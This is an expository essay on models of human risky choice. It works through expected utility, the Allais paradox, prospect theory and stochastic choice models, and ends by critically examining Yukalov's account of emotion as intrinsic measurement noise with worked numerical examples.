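# Emotions and gut feelings as noise in models of choice

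## Rational choice and the ways people depart from it

Decision theory studies how people choose among options with uncertain results, and how they ought to choose. In its standard model, a rational person weights the value of each possible result by its probability, adds these up for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. People often choose differently, and theorists disagree about how to interpret this. The physicist V. I. Yukalov, working with Didier Sornette and other colleagues, proposed that emotions, hunches and other unconscious influences cause the difference, and compared them to the noise that a measuring instrument adds to its readings.

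Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked people to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble that pays 2,500 with probability 33%, 2,400 with probability 66%, and nothing with probability 1%. The gamble pays 2,409 pounds on average (0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400), so anyone who went by averages alone would take it, but 82% chose the certain sum. Yukalov (2023), in *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how machines might imitate human choice, converts the two averages into rational scores of 0.501 for the gamble and 0.499 for the certain sum. He attributes the difference between 0.499 and the observed 0.82 to emotion. On his account, people find the certain sum slightly less useful but much more attractive.

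Taken by itself, though, the 82% majority's choice need not be irrational. Seeing why requires the proper form of the textbook theory.

### Lotteries and expected utility

In this literature, a lottery is any option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities, including a certain sum. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people judge a lottery by the utility of the amounts, meaning how desirable each amount is to them. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. Suppose a person's utility for money is its square root, so that 100 pounds have a utility of 10 and 36 pounds have a utility of 6. An even chance of 100 pounds or nothing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so this person would rather have 36 pounds for certain, although the lottery pays 50 pounds on average. A rational chooser may therefore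 dislike risk, even strongly, as long as the dislike is consistent.

The demand for consistency comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences obey a short set of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. One axiom is transitivity, which requires that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is independence, which requires that a component shared by two lotteries not affect the choice between them. Economists adopted expected utility as their standard of how people should choose under risk, partly because the axioms are so hard to object to, and for a long time they also used it to describe how people do choose (Rick and Loewenstein, 2008, *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*).

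For the person with square-root utility, the certain 2,400 is worth 48.99 units and the gamble is worth 0.33 × 50 + 0.66 × 48.99 = 48.83, so that person takes the certain sum even without any influence from emotion. Yukalov assumes, for simplicity, that utility is proportional to money, and an economist could fairly object that some of what he counts as emotion is ordinary risk aversion. But Kahneman and Tversky also posed a second choice, which rules out this objection.

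### Two majorities that no utility function allows

Removing a 66% chance of winning 2,400 pounds from both options leaves a choice between a 33% chance of 2,500 pounds and a 34% chance of 2,400 pounds, and 83% of people chose the 2,500. The pattern is usually called the Allais paradox, after the French economist Maurice Allais, who devised problems of this form in the early 1950s.

| Choice | Option | Average payment | Share choosing it |
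|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty on offer | 2,500 at 33%, 2,400 at 66%, nothing at 1% | 2,409 | 18% |
| Certainty on offer | 2,400 for certain | 2,400 | 82% |
| No certainty on offer | 2,500 at 33%, otherwise nothing | 825 | 83% |
| No certainty on offer | 2,400 at 34%, otherwise nothing | 816 | 17% |

Write u(x) for the utility of x pounds, whatever shape the function has. A person who maximises expected utility and takes the certain sum must have

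u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0).

If the same person takes 2,500 at 33% over 2,400 at 34%, then

0.33 u(2,500) + 0.67 u(0) > 0.34 u(2,400) + 0.66 u(0),

and subtracting 0.66 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.34 u(2,400).

This is the reverse of the earlier inequality. No utility function satisfies both, so no degree of risk aversion can reconcile these choices with the theory.

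Differences in people's utility functions do not explain this either. By the algebra above, each person would choose the 2,400 in both choices or in neither, so the share choosing it should be the same in both. It was 82% in one and 17% in the other. Yukalov and Yukalova (2026), in *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, the newest statement of the noise theory, put the statistical error in these experiments at about ten percentage points, and the gap is more than six times that. They also treat the 82% on its own as contrary to expected utility theory, which is true only if utility is proportional to money. Without that assumption, both majorities are needed to show a contradiction.

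Prospect theory, the standard repair to expected utility theory, changes two things. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually their present position, and that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. (Rick and Loewenstein imagine a man with a million dollars who has an even chance of winning 20 or losing 10. He thinks about the 20 and the 10, and hardly about ending up with $1,000,020 or $999,990.) They also proposed that people replace probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. These weights explain the Allais pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that certainty keeps its full weight of 1, while 66% counts as 0.60, 34% as 0.33 and 33% as 0.325. If the amounts are left as they are, the gamble is worth 0.325 × 2,500 + 0.60 × 2,400 = 2,252.5, well under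 the certain 2,400. When neither option is certain, a 33% chance of 2,500 is worth 812.5 and a 34% chance of 2,400 is worth 792. The theory therefore predicts the majority choice in both cases. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) later recast it in the "cumulative" form that most economists now use.

For the comparison with Yukalov, it matters that prospect theory's weights describe how people treat probabilities without specifying whether feelings are the cause. It also matters that a person who followed the theory exactly would give the same answer to the same question every time, whereas real people sometimes change their answers.

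### Leaning and wavering

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, showed each participant the same 50 pairs of gambles four times and played out one randomly drawn choice for real money. After excluding inattentive participants and pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, they compared every showing of a pair with every other and found that people made the same choice 80.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. John Hey's 2001 experiment with similar gambles found 89.8%, but it compared only neighbouring rounds. To test whether the surrounding questions influenced people's choices, Spicer and his colleagues repeated some rounds in the same order and others in a different one. The order made no difference, and they concluded that most of the inconsistency comes from inside the person.

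People depart from the rational model in two ways. One is systematic bias, where they depart from it in a predictable direction, as when they favour certainty in the Allais pair. The other is variability, where one person answers the same question differently on different occasions, and this is what most people would understand by noise. A bathroom scale can have either fault. It may read two kilos heavy at every weighing, or it may give a slightly different figure each time. Averaging many weighings evens out the scatter but doesn't correct the two-kilo error.

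Inconsistency and systematic departure from expected utility theory are independent faults. Someone who chose the certain 2,400 and the 2,500 ticket all ten times they were asked would be perfectly consistent but would still violate the theory. Someone else might change answers from day to day and yet, on balance, favour the option with the higher expected utility. In an experiment by Spicer and his colleagues, participants became more consistent over four rounds, but their choices came no closer to expected value or expected utility. They relied increasingly on simple rules of thumb. If inconsistency were the only thing separating people from the rational model, their choices should have moved closer to it as they became more consistent.

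Occasional slips cannot produce the Allais pattern in the most obvious way, because they pull a share towards an even split and do not create a new lean. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, confirmed in their experiments that people reverse themselves most often when the options are close in value to them. But the subtraction that gives the contradiction above also shows that the difference in expected utility between the options is the same in both of Kahneman and Tversky's choices. If the chance of a slip depends only on that difference, the same share of people should choose the 2,400 each time, so the jump from 17% to 82% must have another cause.

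A percentage from a single round of questions may not show which fault is at work. The figure of 82% might describe a hundred people of whom 82 would always take the certain sum, a hundred people who each have an 82% chance of taking it, or some mixture, and only asking the same people repeatedly can distinguish these cases. Theorists use the term "choice probability" for all of them. Yukalov calls it a behavioural probability and explicitly lets the term cover both the share of a group and the frequency with which one person makes a choice.

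Yukalov gives emotion two roles. He holds that it makes choices vary randomly from person to person and from moment to moment, which is noise in the ordinary sense. He also holds that it shifts the average choice, and he adds it to the rational score as a separate term, positive for the attractive option and negative for the other. Explaining the 82% figure requires a systematic shift toward one option, and showing that emotion causes both this shift and the random variation takes a further argument.

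### What the words mean

Economists call people rational if their preferences are consistent in the way the axioms require, whatever those people want. Yukalov instead calls reasoning rational if it follows explicit rules for evaluating how useful an option is, and he calls influences irrational if no one can write them down as such rules. He doesn't mean "irrational" as a criticism. He points out that fear warns people of danger before they have worked out what the danger is, and that feelings can reflect what people have learned from experience.

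He uses "emotion" very broadly, to cover emotions proper, subconscious guesses, gut feelings and intuition, "all of which we shall, for brevity, call emotions". A psychologist would normally separate some of these. Fear and anger are emotions. A gut feeling is an inclination towards an option that the person can't give reasons for, and it may involve very little emotion, as when an experienced buyer thinks a price looks wrong.

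Kahneman and Tversky asked about hypothetical money and did not measure what anyone felt. Yukalov's "emotion" in their data is therefore whatever remains after he subtracts a calculated score from an observed share. That remainder would also contain ordinary risk aversion, a misjudged probability or a habit of playing safe. Some of it may well be feeling, but the subtraction cannot show how much.

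Psychologists who study feelings directly make finer distinctions. Rick and Loewenstein illustrate theirs with an investor, Laura, who is deciding whether to buy a stock. She may predict that she would be disappointed if the price fell. This is an expected emotion, which at the moment of choice is only a thought about a later feeling. She may also feel afraid now as she pictures the fall. Her fear is an immediate emotion, and an integral one because it arises from the decision itself. And she may be in a mood left over from the television programme that was on while she telephoned her broker. That mood is immediate too, but incidental, because it has no bearing on the stock. Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, distinguish integral from incidental feelings in much the same way, and observe that researchers have seldom studied the two together.

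Expected emotions fit easily into expected utility theory, since a person may assign a high utility to an outcome because it will feel pleasant. Integral emotions fit if we assume that people know their own tastes imperfectly, so that Laura can learn something from her fear about how much she would mind a loss. Incidental emotions do not fit, since by definition they are unrelated to the consequences of the choice.

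Feelings also differ in how well the word "noise" suits them. A passing mood varies from person to person and day to day, so it is the natural candidate for noise. The thought of ending up with nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 pounds comes from the option itself and is likely to push most people the same way, which makes it a candidate for bias. In *Emotion and Decision Making*, a review of 35 years of research, Lerner, Li and colleagues (2015) conclude that emotions drive decisions in predictable ways, sometimes for the worse and sometimes for the better, as one would expect of a bias but not of noise.

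Researchers have long disagreed about whether emotion can be separated from reasoning. Some psychologists hold that emotion comes first and does not depend on cognition, others that it always depends on it, and still others that the dispute is mostly about definitions. The evidence from the brain is also unsettled. Researchers often assign emotion to the amygdala and reasoning to the lateral prefrontal cortex, while their critics argue that complex behaviour arises from shifting networks of areas, none of them specifically emotional or cognitive. Yukalov described both positions in his 2023 review and adopted the division only as a working convention for describing decisions. But in 2026 he and Yukalova called it generally accepted that emotion and logic add to each other, and cited their different locations in the brain as a reason for adding the two terms in their formula. If the critics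 are right, that reason fails, and the difference between 0.82 and 0.499 need not correspond to any separate process in the person who chose.

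## Where randomness enters a model of choice

Psychologists and economists added randomness to models of choice long before Yukalov did. Most of their models share a core theory, in which a person gives each option a value and prefers the one with the higher value, but they differ in the step at which randomness enters. Loomes and Sugden (1995) showed in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories* that the same core theory can yield very different predictions, some of them surprising, depending on how the noise is added.

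In the formulas below, U(A) and U(B) are the expected utilities of options A and B, and P(A) is the probability that a person picks A over B.

### Slips, misjudgements and changes of taste

The simplest assumption is that people evaluate both options correctly and now and then take the wrong one, as someone might press the wrong button. Economists call this a tremble. If e is the chance of a slip, then

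P(A) = 1 − e when U(A) > U(B), and P(A) = e when U(A) < U(B).

The chance e is the same for every pair of options, however close they are in value. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people reverse their choices most often when they value two options almost equally.

Models in the tradition of Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, put the error in the comparison instead. Someone who lifts two nearly equal weights will often misjudge which is heavier, and will seldom misjudge two very different ones. Let ε be a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative, and let μ be a number that sets its size. Then

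P(A) = Pr[U(A) − U(B) + με > 0].

If ε follows the bell curve, this is the probit rule. If it follows the logistic distribution, which has slightly fatter tails, it is the logit rule:

P(A) = exp(U(A)/μ) / [exp(U(A)/μ) + exp(U(B)/μ)].

The person nearly always takes the better option when μ is close to zero, but the choice is close to a coin toss when μ is very large.

The logit rule is a special case of a formula that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, in which people choose options in proportion to some positive value v, so that P(A) = v(A)/[v(A) + v(B)]. Setting v(A) to exp(U(A)/μ) gives the logit rule. Setting it to the average payment gives the scores that Yukalov calls rational. In the choice between 2,400 pounds for certain and the gamble, which pays 2,409 pounds on average, the gamble's score is 2,409/(2,409 + 2,400) = 0.501. This score is close to one half because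 it depends on the ratio of the two payments, which is almost 1. The logit rule depends on their difference of nine pounds, and with μ equal to one pound it puts the chance of taking the gamble at 99.99%. A person who followed Yukalov's rational score would therefore choose almost at random between the two options, even before emotion is added to the model.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone had placed the randomness a step earlier, in the values themselves. In his model people compare without error, but the value of each option fluctuates from moment to moment:

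P(A) = Pr[U(A) + ε_A > U(B) + ε_B].

Economists call these random utility models. In a choice between two options, only the difference between ε_A and ε_B matters, so the formula is equivalent to Fechner's. If the two fluctuations are independent and follow the same double-exponential distribution, the formula is exactly the logit rule. Choices between two options therefore cannot show whether someone makes errors in comparing steady values or accurately compares values that fluctuate.

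Whole rankings vary in a random preference model. As Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, describes it, each person has a set of preference orderings and draws one of them at random for each decision. The person then follows that ordering without error. Suppose, for instance, that the utility of x pounds is x to the power a, and that a changes from one occasion to the next. Then

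P(A) = Pr[a takes a value for which U_a(A) > U_a(B)],

where U_a is the expected utility calculated with that value of a. A low a makes the person cautious and a high a makes the person bold, but at any one moment the person is perfectly coherent.

None of these models describes how long a decision takes, and accumulation models were built to do so. In the drift-diffusion model, a running total of evidence starts at zero and moves towards A or B at an average speed d, the drift, while noise of size s jostles it at every instant. When the total reaches +b the person takes A, and when it reaches −b the person takes B. The chance of taking A works out as

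P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2bd/s²)].

If the drift equals the difference in expected utility, this is the logit rule again, with μ = s²/(2b). The noise level μ therefore depends partly on how much evidence people want before they act. Someone who doubles the threshold b halves μ and takes longer to decide. In decision field theory, a related model, the noise comes from shifts in attention. As a person thinks first of winning 100 pounds and then of ending up with nothing, the running total moves towards the gamble and then away from it. A feeling could enter such a model as a change in the drift, the starting point or the threshold.

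### Four choices under three kinds of noise

The person with square-root utility in the earlier example prefers 36 pounds for certain to an even chance of 100 pounds or nothing, but might still take the gamble one time in five over many occasions. The tremble, logit and random preference models can all reproduce that rate. The tremble model does so with e = 0.20 and the logit model with μ = 0.72. The random preference model can do so if the exponent a, which sets the taste for risk, varies between occasions, with all values from 0.2 to 0.8 equally likely. The square root (a = 0.5) is in the middle of that range. The gamble is the better option whenever a exceeds 0.68, which happens on about a fifth of occasions.

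With these settings fixed, the models make different predictions about other choices. The table gives the chance that the person takes the second option, which has the lower expected utility in every row under the square-root utility function.

| Choice | Utility gap | Tremble | Logit | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 for certain, or an even chance of 100 | 1.0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 26 for certain, or an even chance of 100 | 0.1 | 20% | 47% | 48% |
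| 36 for certain, or 25 for certain | 1.0 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 3,600 for certain, or an even chance of 10,000 | 10.0 | 20% | about one in a million | 20% |

The second row is a near tie, and only the tremble model makes the person as decisive there as in the first row. In the third row, one option is worse in every respect. The logit rule treats this choice like the one in the first row because the gap in utility is the same, so it predicts that the person will take 25 pounds over 36 one time in five, which people don't do. Random preference rules out such choices because every ordering the person might draw ranks more money above less. The last row multiplies the payments in the first row by a hundred. If utility is a power function, this doesn't change the choice probabilities under random preference, but it nearly removes the noise under the logit rule.

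Ruling out inferior choices altogether is a little too strict, because people sometimes make careless mistakes. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, fitted various combinations of these models to data from two groups of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices. The best-fitting version combined random preference with a small tremble, which allows for such mistakes, and its core theory used weighted probabilities instead of expected utility.

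The model's expected-utility core needs changing because it cannot explain the two majority choices in the Allais problem, even if people make errors that depend on the gap in expected utility or have different utility functions. Random preference does not help, because it only lets one person's utility function vary from one occasion to the next.

### Subconscious influence or missing information

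A formula for noise does not specify what the noise consists of. *The Nash Demand Game Revisited* (2001), a paper on bargaining between people who make mistakes, gives three interpretations of the same error term. People's preferences may shift slightly, so that someone takes a risky option when elated but avoids it when dejected. Their preferences may be stable but their calculations poor, as with an auctioneer who is short of time or mishears a price. Or people may have no conscious utility function and follow subconscious preferences.

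The paper credits the idea of subconscious preferences to Chen, Friedman and Thisse's *Boundedly rational Nash equilibrium* (1997), which used the logit rule to describe players anywhere between complete rationality and uniformly random choice. On this reading, the subconscious influence is the utility itself. People can't report what they want, but their preferences affect how often they choose each option. Yukalov instead uses utility to represent conscious evaluation and adds the subconscious influence to it.

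In the tradition that goes back to Fechner and Thurstone, the fluctuation is also inside the person, and judgements vary because the brain's representation of the thing judged varies. People notice only the result of that variation, so it would count as a subconscious influence in Yukalov's broad sense. But Thurstone's model began as an account of perception, and it works equally well for a person who feels nothing about the options.

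Economists who use random utility to study demand usually interpret the random term ε as what they don't know about the person choosing. A commuter may take the bus every day for a reason that surveys don't cover, such as a friend on the same route. The choice looks partly random to the economist, even though the commuter isn't wavering. Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, describe ε as a part of the person's utility that is hidden from the observer, and complain that models built on it often don't discuss what causes the variation.

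Kovalenko and her colleagues, who include Yukalov and Sornette, take the stronger view that every choice has a random part, as every measurement does in quantum mechanics. They suggest that this part represents hidden processes among neurons. They were testing quantum decision theory, Yukalov and Sornette's theory of choice, which borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement. They compare the usual approach to classical statistical physics, where particles follow exact laws and chance comes in only because nobody can measure everything. Yukalov and Yukalova likewise describe noise in choice as intrinsic, meaning that complete information would not make choice certain, because the brain's networks are variable and locally unstable.

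Choices can also vary for more everyday reasons. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) mention people who know what they like best but occasionally try something else, people whose attention wanders, and people who vary their choices on purpose. Kovalenko and her colleagues add that variation may be useful over time, since someone who never tries an apparently inferior option cannot find out that it has improved.

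### Noise that pushes choices one way

Errors that are equally likely to go either way pull the shares of people choosing each option towards an even split. Lopsided errors can favour one option. Suppose people misjudge the value of a lottery, but never rate it above its best prize or below its worst. The gamble worth 2,409 pounds on average has a best prize of 2,500, so an error can raise its value by at most 91 pounds but can lower it by over 2,000. A certain 2,400 pounds is always valued correctly, because its best and worst prizes are the same. If the errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 500 pounds (an invented figure) and people value money in proportion to its amount, 86% of them would take the certain sum, although it is worth slightly less.

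This crude version explains only part of the Allais pattern. When no option is certain, it predicts that about half of people will choose the 2,400, but Kahneman and Tversky found that only 17% did. Still, it shows that errors alone can produce a lean of the right size toward the certain option. More careful versions do better, and Kovalenko and her colleagues cite a finding that expected utility with truncated errors explains experimental data at least as well as cumulative prospect theory.

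*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) gives a fuller account, in which the noise lies in how people represent numbers. When people guess how many dots are on a screen without counting, their errors grow in proportion to the number of dots. Psychologists explain this by supposing that the brain places numbers on a logarithmic scale with some random error. There is evidence that the brain does much the same with written numerals when people judge an amount by feel rather than calculating.

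In the model, a person must choose between a certain amount C and a probability p of a larger amount X. The brain registers each amount as a noisy signal, r_X or r_C, which is a random draw from a bell curve centred on log X or log C with spread ν. The person then infers the amounts from the signals. Since a signal may be wrong, the sensible inference is to pull each estimate towards the amounts one usually meets. If the logarithms of those usual amounts have spread σ, the estimates vary with the signals by a factor

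β = σ²/(σ² + ν²),

which is below 1 whenever there is any noise. The person takes the gamble if p times the estimate of X exceeds the estimate of C. This comes to

P(gamble) = Φ[(log(X/C) − (1/β) log(1/p)) / (√2 ν)],

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, the function that also appears in the probit rule.

This looks like a dislike of risk. Suppose β is 0.9 and the gamble is fair, with an even chance of twice the certain amount. Because both estimates are pulled towards the middle, the doubled amount will typically seem only 1.87 times as large as the certain one (2 to the power 0.9). Half of 1.87 is 0.93, so the gamble seems worth 7% less than the certain sum, and the person turns it down more often than not. To be indifferent, the person needs X to be 2.16 times C. Yet this person wants only to have as much money as possible on average, and is making the best use of imprecise signals.

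Khaw and colleagues wanted to explain why people often turn down small bets at better than fair odds. A smooth utility function is almost straight over a few pounds, so expected utility theory implies that people should be close to indifferent to small risks. In the noise model, people need the same percentage of extra payment at every stake, because only the ratio X/C enters the formula.

They tested this on 20 students at Columbia University. Each student made several hundred choices, for real money, between a guaranteed sum of $5.55 to $31.40 and a 58% chance of winning up to four times as much. The amounts and the probability were not round numbers, so that the students would judge rather than calculate. As the model predicts, the chance of taking the gamble depended almost entirely on the ratio of the two amounts. The one visible exception was the largest sum, at which the students responded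 less sharply to the ratio. The model also fitted the choices better than probit and logit random utility models with the same number of adjustable parameters, both in the data used for fitting and in held-out data. The last row of the table above shows the contrast with the logit rule, under which the scale of the payments matters a great deal.

In the model, ν produces both the scatter and the apparent caution, so the two should be correlated. Students whose choices varied more were indeed more averse to small risks. Other researchers replicated this result and found that both traits were correlated with imprecision on a separate test of judging numbers. For losses, the model implies a tendency to gamble, which Kahneman and Tversky had also observed. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) later extended the theory to distortions like those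 in prospect theory.

The theory has limits that its authors acknowledge. They don't expect anyone to choose $20 over $22, because people compare those amounts by counting, and careful, numerate adults can calculate an average exactly. The size of the payments may also matter more once they reach hundreds of dollars, as an earlier experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury suggested.

The result supports Yukalov's idea that one source of noise can both make choices vary and shift their average. But the noise here is imprecision about numbers, which adds another possible non-emotional explanation for the gap he measures.

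### The same 91 choices two weeks apart

If noise arose only because the observer didn't know people's stable tastes, people would make the same choice when they faced the same question again. Kovalenko and her colleagues examined this with data that Ryan Murphy and Robert ten Brincke had used to fit prospect theory. The 142 participants, recruited through the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries in two sessions about two weeks apart. Each lottery had two possible outcomes between −100 and 100 units of money, and the pairs offered only gains, only losses or a mixture. The experimenters reversed the order of the questions for the second session and paid people according to one lottery drawn at random.

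In 87 of the 91 pairs of lotteries, the more popular option in the first session was also the more popular one in the second. In three of the four exceptions, the two lotteries' average payments were less than four units apart, and in the fourth they were about ten units apart. Individual choices were much less stable. The average person reversed just over 29% of their choices, and in 48 of the pairs more than 30% of people switched.

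Kovalenko and her colleagues then asked whether the group's shares could predict the individual reversals. Suppose that everyone has the same probability p of taking the more popular lottery in a pair, and that nobody remembers the earlier answer. A person can reverse by taking the popular lottery first and the other one later, with probability p(1 − p), or by doing the opposite, with probability (1 − p)p. So

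P(reversal) = 2p(1 − p).

The value of p comes from the first session, so there is nothing left to adjust. If 90% of people chose the popular lottery, 18% should reverse. If 75% did, 37.5% should, and if 50% did, 50% should.

The observed reversals follow this curve well for pairs with a clear favourite, where more than about 75% of people agreed, but fall below it for close pairs. One likely reason is that people differ. If half of a group always takes A and the other half always B, the split is even and nobody reverses. More generally, if each person has their own probability of taking the popular lottery, the expected rate of reversals is 2p(1 − p) minus twice the variance of those probabilities across people. Any difference between people therefore lowers the rate, and the differences can be largest near an even split. Memory could also lower the rate if people recalled their first answer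 and repeated it, though Kovalenko and her colleagues thought this unlikely after two weeks and a change of order.

The repair in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* is to divide people into two groups. For each person, the researchers worked out how often that person sided with the majority. A statistical test strongly favoured two clusters over one, with 103 people (73%) who sided with the majority in about 76% of pairs and 39 people (27%) who did so in about 61%. They called the groups "majoritarian" and "contrarian", and gave each its own probability of taking the popular lottery:

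majoritarians: p + 0.6p(1 − p); contrarians: p − 1.6p(1 − p).

At an even split, this makes the two probabilities 0.65 and 0.10, and the expected reversal rate drops from 50% to 38%. The new curve fits the data closely.

This success is less impressive than the first, because the researchers chose the 0.6 and the 1.6 to fit the reversals that the formula was meant to explain. The labels are also misleading, since the "contrarians" side with the majority 61% of the time. The fitted formula has them doing so only 49% of the time on average, and the majoritarians 85% of the time. To fit the reversals, the formula has to put the groups further apart than they were when the researchers identified them. Perhaps people differ from one pair to another in ways that two groups cannot capture, with one person minding large losses and another liking long shots.

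Even so, the data show both randomness and differences between people. People with fixed tastes would not have reversed 29% of their choices, however much they differed from one another. If everyone had shared the same choice probabilities, people would have reversed more of their choices.

The argument for 2p(1 − p) works for any source of variation that starts afresh in each session, including trembles, misjudged numbers, moods and daily changes in the weather. An unmeasured quantity that changed between the sessions would look the same as an intrinsically random choice. The result therefore supports only the weaker claim that the same person's choices vary, although Kovalenko and her colleagues present it as direct support for the view that choice may be intrinsically probabilistic.

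Two sessions also cannot distinguish people who waver from people who changed their minds permanently. Shorter intervals between trials help. In the experiment by Spicer and his colleagues, people reversed about 19% of their choices between rounds, and the textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory* describes the share of reversals as substantial whether minutes or days separate the trials. Lasting changes of taste are unlikely to cause reversals within minutes, though wandering attention or a passing feeling still could.

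## Emotion as the intrinsic noise of a measurement

Yukalov's comparison of emotion with the noise of a measuring instrument is one account of where the variation in a person's choices comes from.

### Choosing and measuring

Yukalov's 2023 review compares decisions to quantum measurements, starting from a remark by John von Neumann, who helped to found both expected utility theory and the mathematics of quantum mechanics. Von Neumann noted that the quantum theory of measurement can be read as a theory of decision. Each process ends in one of several possible results, either a reading or a choice. The theory gives the probability of each result, and an observer checks it by counting how often that result occurs.

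Measuring devices are also noisy. Some noise reaches a device from outside, as when a passing lorry shakes a balance. Other noise is intrinsic, which means the device itself adds it to the reading as it measures, as an amplifier adds hiss. Yukalov then treats emotions, gut feelings and hunches as intrinsic noise, because they arise inside the person during the decision, without conscious control.

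Yukalov writes that emotions can either hinder or help a decision, much as noise can hinder or help a measurement. A detector that responds only above a certain threshold will miss a faint signal, but a little noise may occasionally lift the signal over the threshold. Physicists have also learned from noise itself, using the random jitter of electric currents to measure the charge of the electron.

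The step from emotion to noise is the weakest in the argument. Emotion counts as intrinsic noise because it arises within the person without deliberate control, but other things do too, such as the imprecise sense of number that Khaw and colleagues used to explain caution about small bets. Yukalov concedes that nobody knows the explicit nature of the noise that stands for emotion, so he compares only the general structure of the probabilities. A technician can also measure a balance's noise by weighing a known mass, whereas there is no known "true" preference to test a person with.

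### Utility plus attraction from a density matrix

The formula comes from an effect called interference. In quantum theory each possibility has an amplitude, a number that may be positive, negative or complex, and the square of its size gives a probability. When an outcome can happen in two indistinguishable ways, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring. Two amplitudes of 0.5 give (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1, while their separate squares add up to 0.5. If one of them is −0.5, the result is 0. Interference is the difference between the two calculations, and it can raise or lower a probability.

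In Yukalov's version, the interfering possibilities are emotions. He assumes a set of elementary emotions, such as joy, fear and anger, which he calls noise modes. Considering option n evokes a blend of them, in which emotion μ has strength a_n(μ). The list of these strengths for one option is its noise vector. An observer always records the option together with its blend of emotions, which Yukalov calls a noise-decorated alternative.

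A density matrix describes the person's state of mind. It is a square table with a row and a column for every combination of an option and an emotion. The diagonal entries are ordinary probabilities, which add up to 1. The entries off the diagonal record how far two combinations can interfere, and if they are all zero the table is only a list of probabilities. For the choice of option n, only the block of the table that belongs to that option matters. Write ρ_n(μ,ν) for its entry in the row of emotion μ and the column of emotion ν. When all the numbers are real, the rule for quantum probabilities gives

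p(n) = Σ a_n(μ) a_n(ν) ρ_n(μ,ν), summed over all μ and ν.

(With complex numbers, the first factor becomes its complex conjugate.) Yukalov splits this sum in two. The terms in which μ and ν are the same emotion form the utility factor,

f(n) = Σ a_n(μ)² ρ_n(μ,μ),

and the terms that pair two different emotions form the attraction factor,

q(n) = Σ a_n(μ) a_n(ν) ρ_n(μ,ν), summed over μ ≠ ν.

The probability of choosing alternative n is p(n) = f(n) + q(n), where f is the utility factor and q is the attraction factor, which comes from interference. The utility factor contains only squares and probabilities, so it is never negative, and Yukalov interprets it as the probability that rational evaluation alone would give. The attraction factor can be positive or negative. Physicists call the loss of interference decoherence and use it to explain why large objects behave classically. In the theory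 of choice, decoherence corresponds to the absence of emotion, when q is zero and p equals f.

Two further conditions are needed. The noise-decorated options do not exhaust everything the density matrix allows, because a person might lean towards an option with some other blend of feelings, so their probabilities need not add up to 1. Yukalov therefore requires that they do. He also requires the utility factors to add up to 1, since he wants to read them as probabilities in their own right. Subtracting one total from the other gives

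Σ q(n) = Σ p(n) − Σ f(n) = 1 − 1 = 0.

This is the alternation law. Whatever attraction adds to the probability of some options, it must take from others.

### Hope and fear in a two-option choice

Suppose a person must choose between options A and B and can feel only hope and fear. Each option evokes both emotions with strength 1, so both noise vectors are (1, 1). Let the two blocks of the density matrix be as follows, where c is a number between −1 and 1.

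| | Hope–hope | Fear–fear | Hope–fear | Fear–hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | ¼ | ¼ | c/4 | c/4 |
| Option B | ¼ | ¼ | −c/4 | −c/4 |

The four diagonal entries add up to 1, as they should. For both options the utility factor is ¼ + ¼ = ½. The attraction factor is c/4 + c/4 = c/2 for A and −c/2 for B, so

p(A) = ½ + c/2 and p(B) = ½ − c/2.

With c = ½ the attraction factors are +¼ and −¼, and the person takes A with probability 75%. With c = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and with c = 1 the person always takes A. The mathematics allows all of these values and gives no reason to prefer one. Setting c to 0.64 would reproduce the 82% who took Kahneman and Tversky's certain sum, but only because 0.64 was calculated from that 82%. Yukalov accepts this, writing that quantum theory by itself provides no rules for calculating the probabilities of decisions, and that fitting the interference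 term does not explain it.

Nothing in the example's calculation marks hope as pleasant or fear as unpleasant. A is attractive and B repulsive because of the sign of c, even though both options stir up the same emotions with the same strength. If an option stirs up only one emotion, there are no pairs to interfere, so q is zero. Someone who feels only dread about an option would then choose it exactly as often as rational evaluation recommends. Yukalov cites research in which people seldom report one emotion without others, so the case may be rare, but it seems odd that pure dread would have no effect on choice.

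"Noise" is also a strange name for q, because once the noise vectors and the density matrix are fixed, q is a fixed number that pushes the choice one way. Choices would vary even without q, since a person with no emotions still chooses at random, with probabilities f. In the example, such a person would reverse 50% of repeated choices, by the formula 2p(1 − p). With q = ±¼ the rate falls to 37.5%, so emotion makes the person more predictable. In the formula for a single choice, then, q represents only the systematic shift, which is one of the two roles Yukalov gives emotion.

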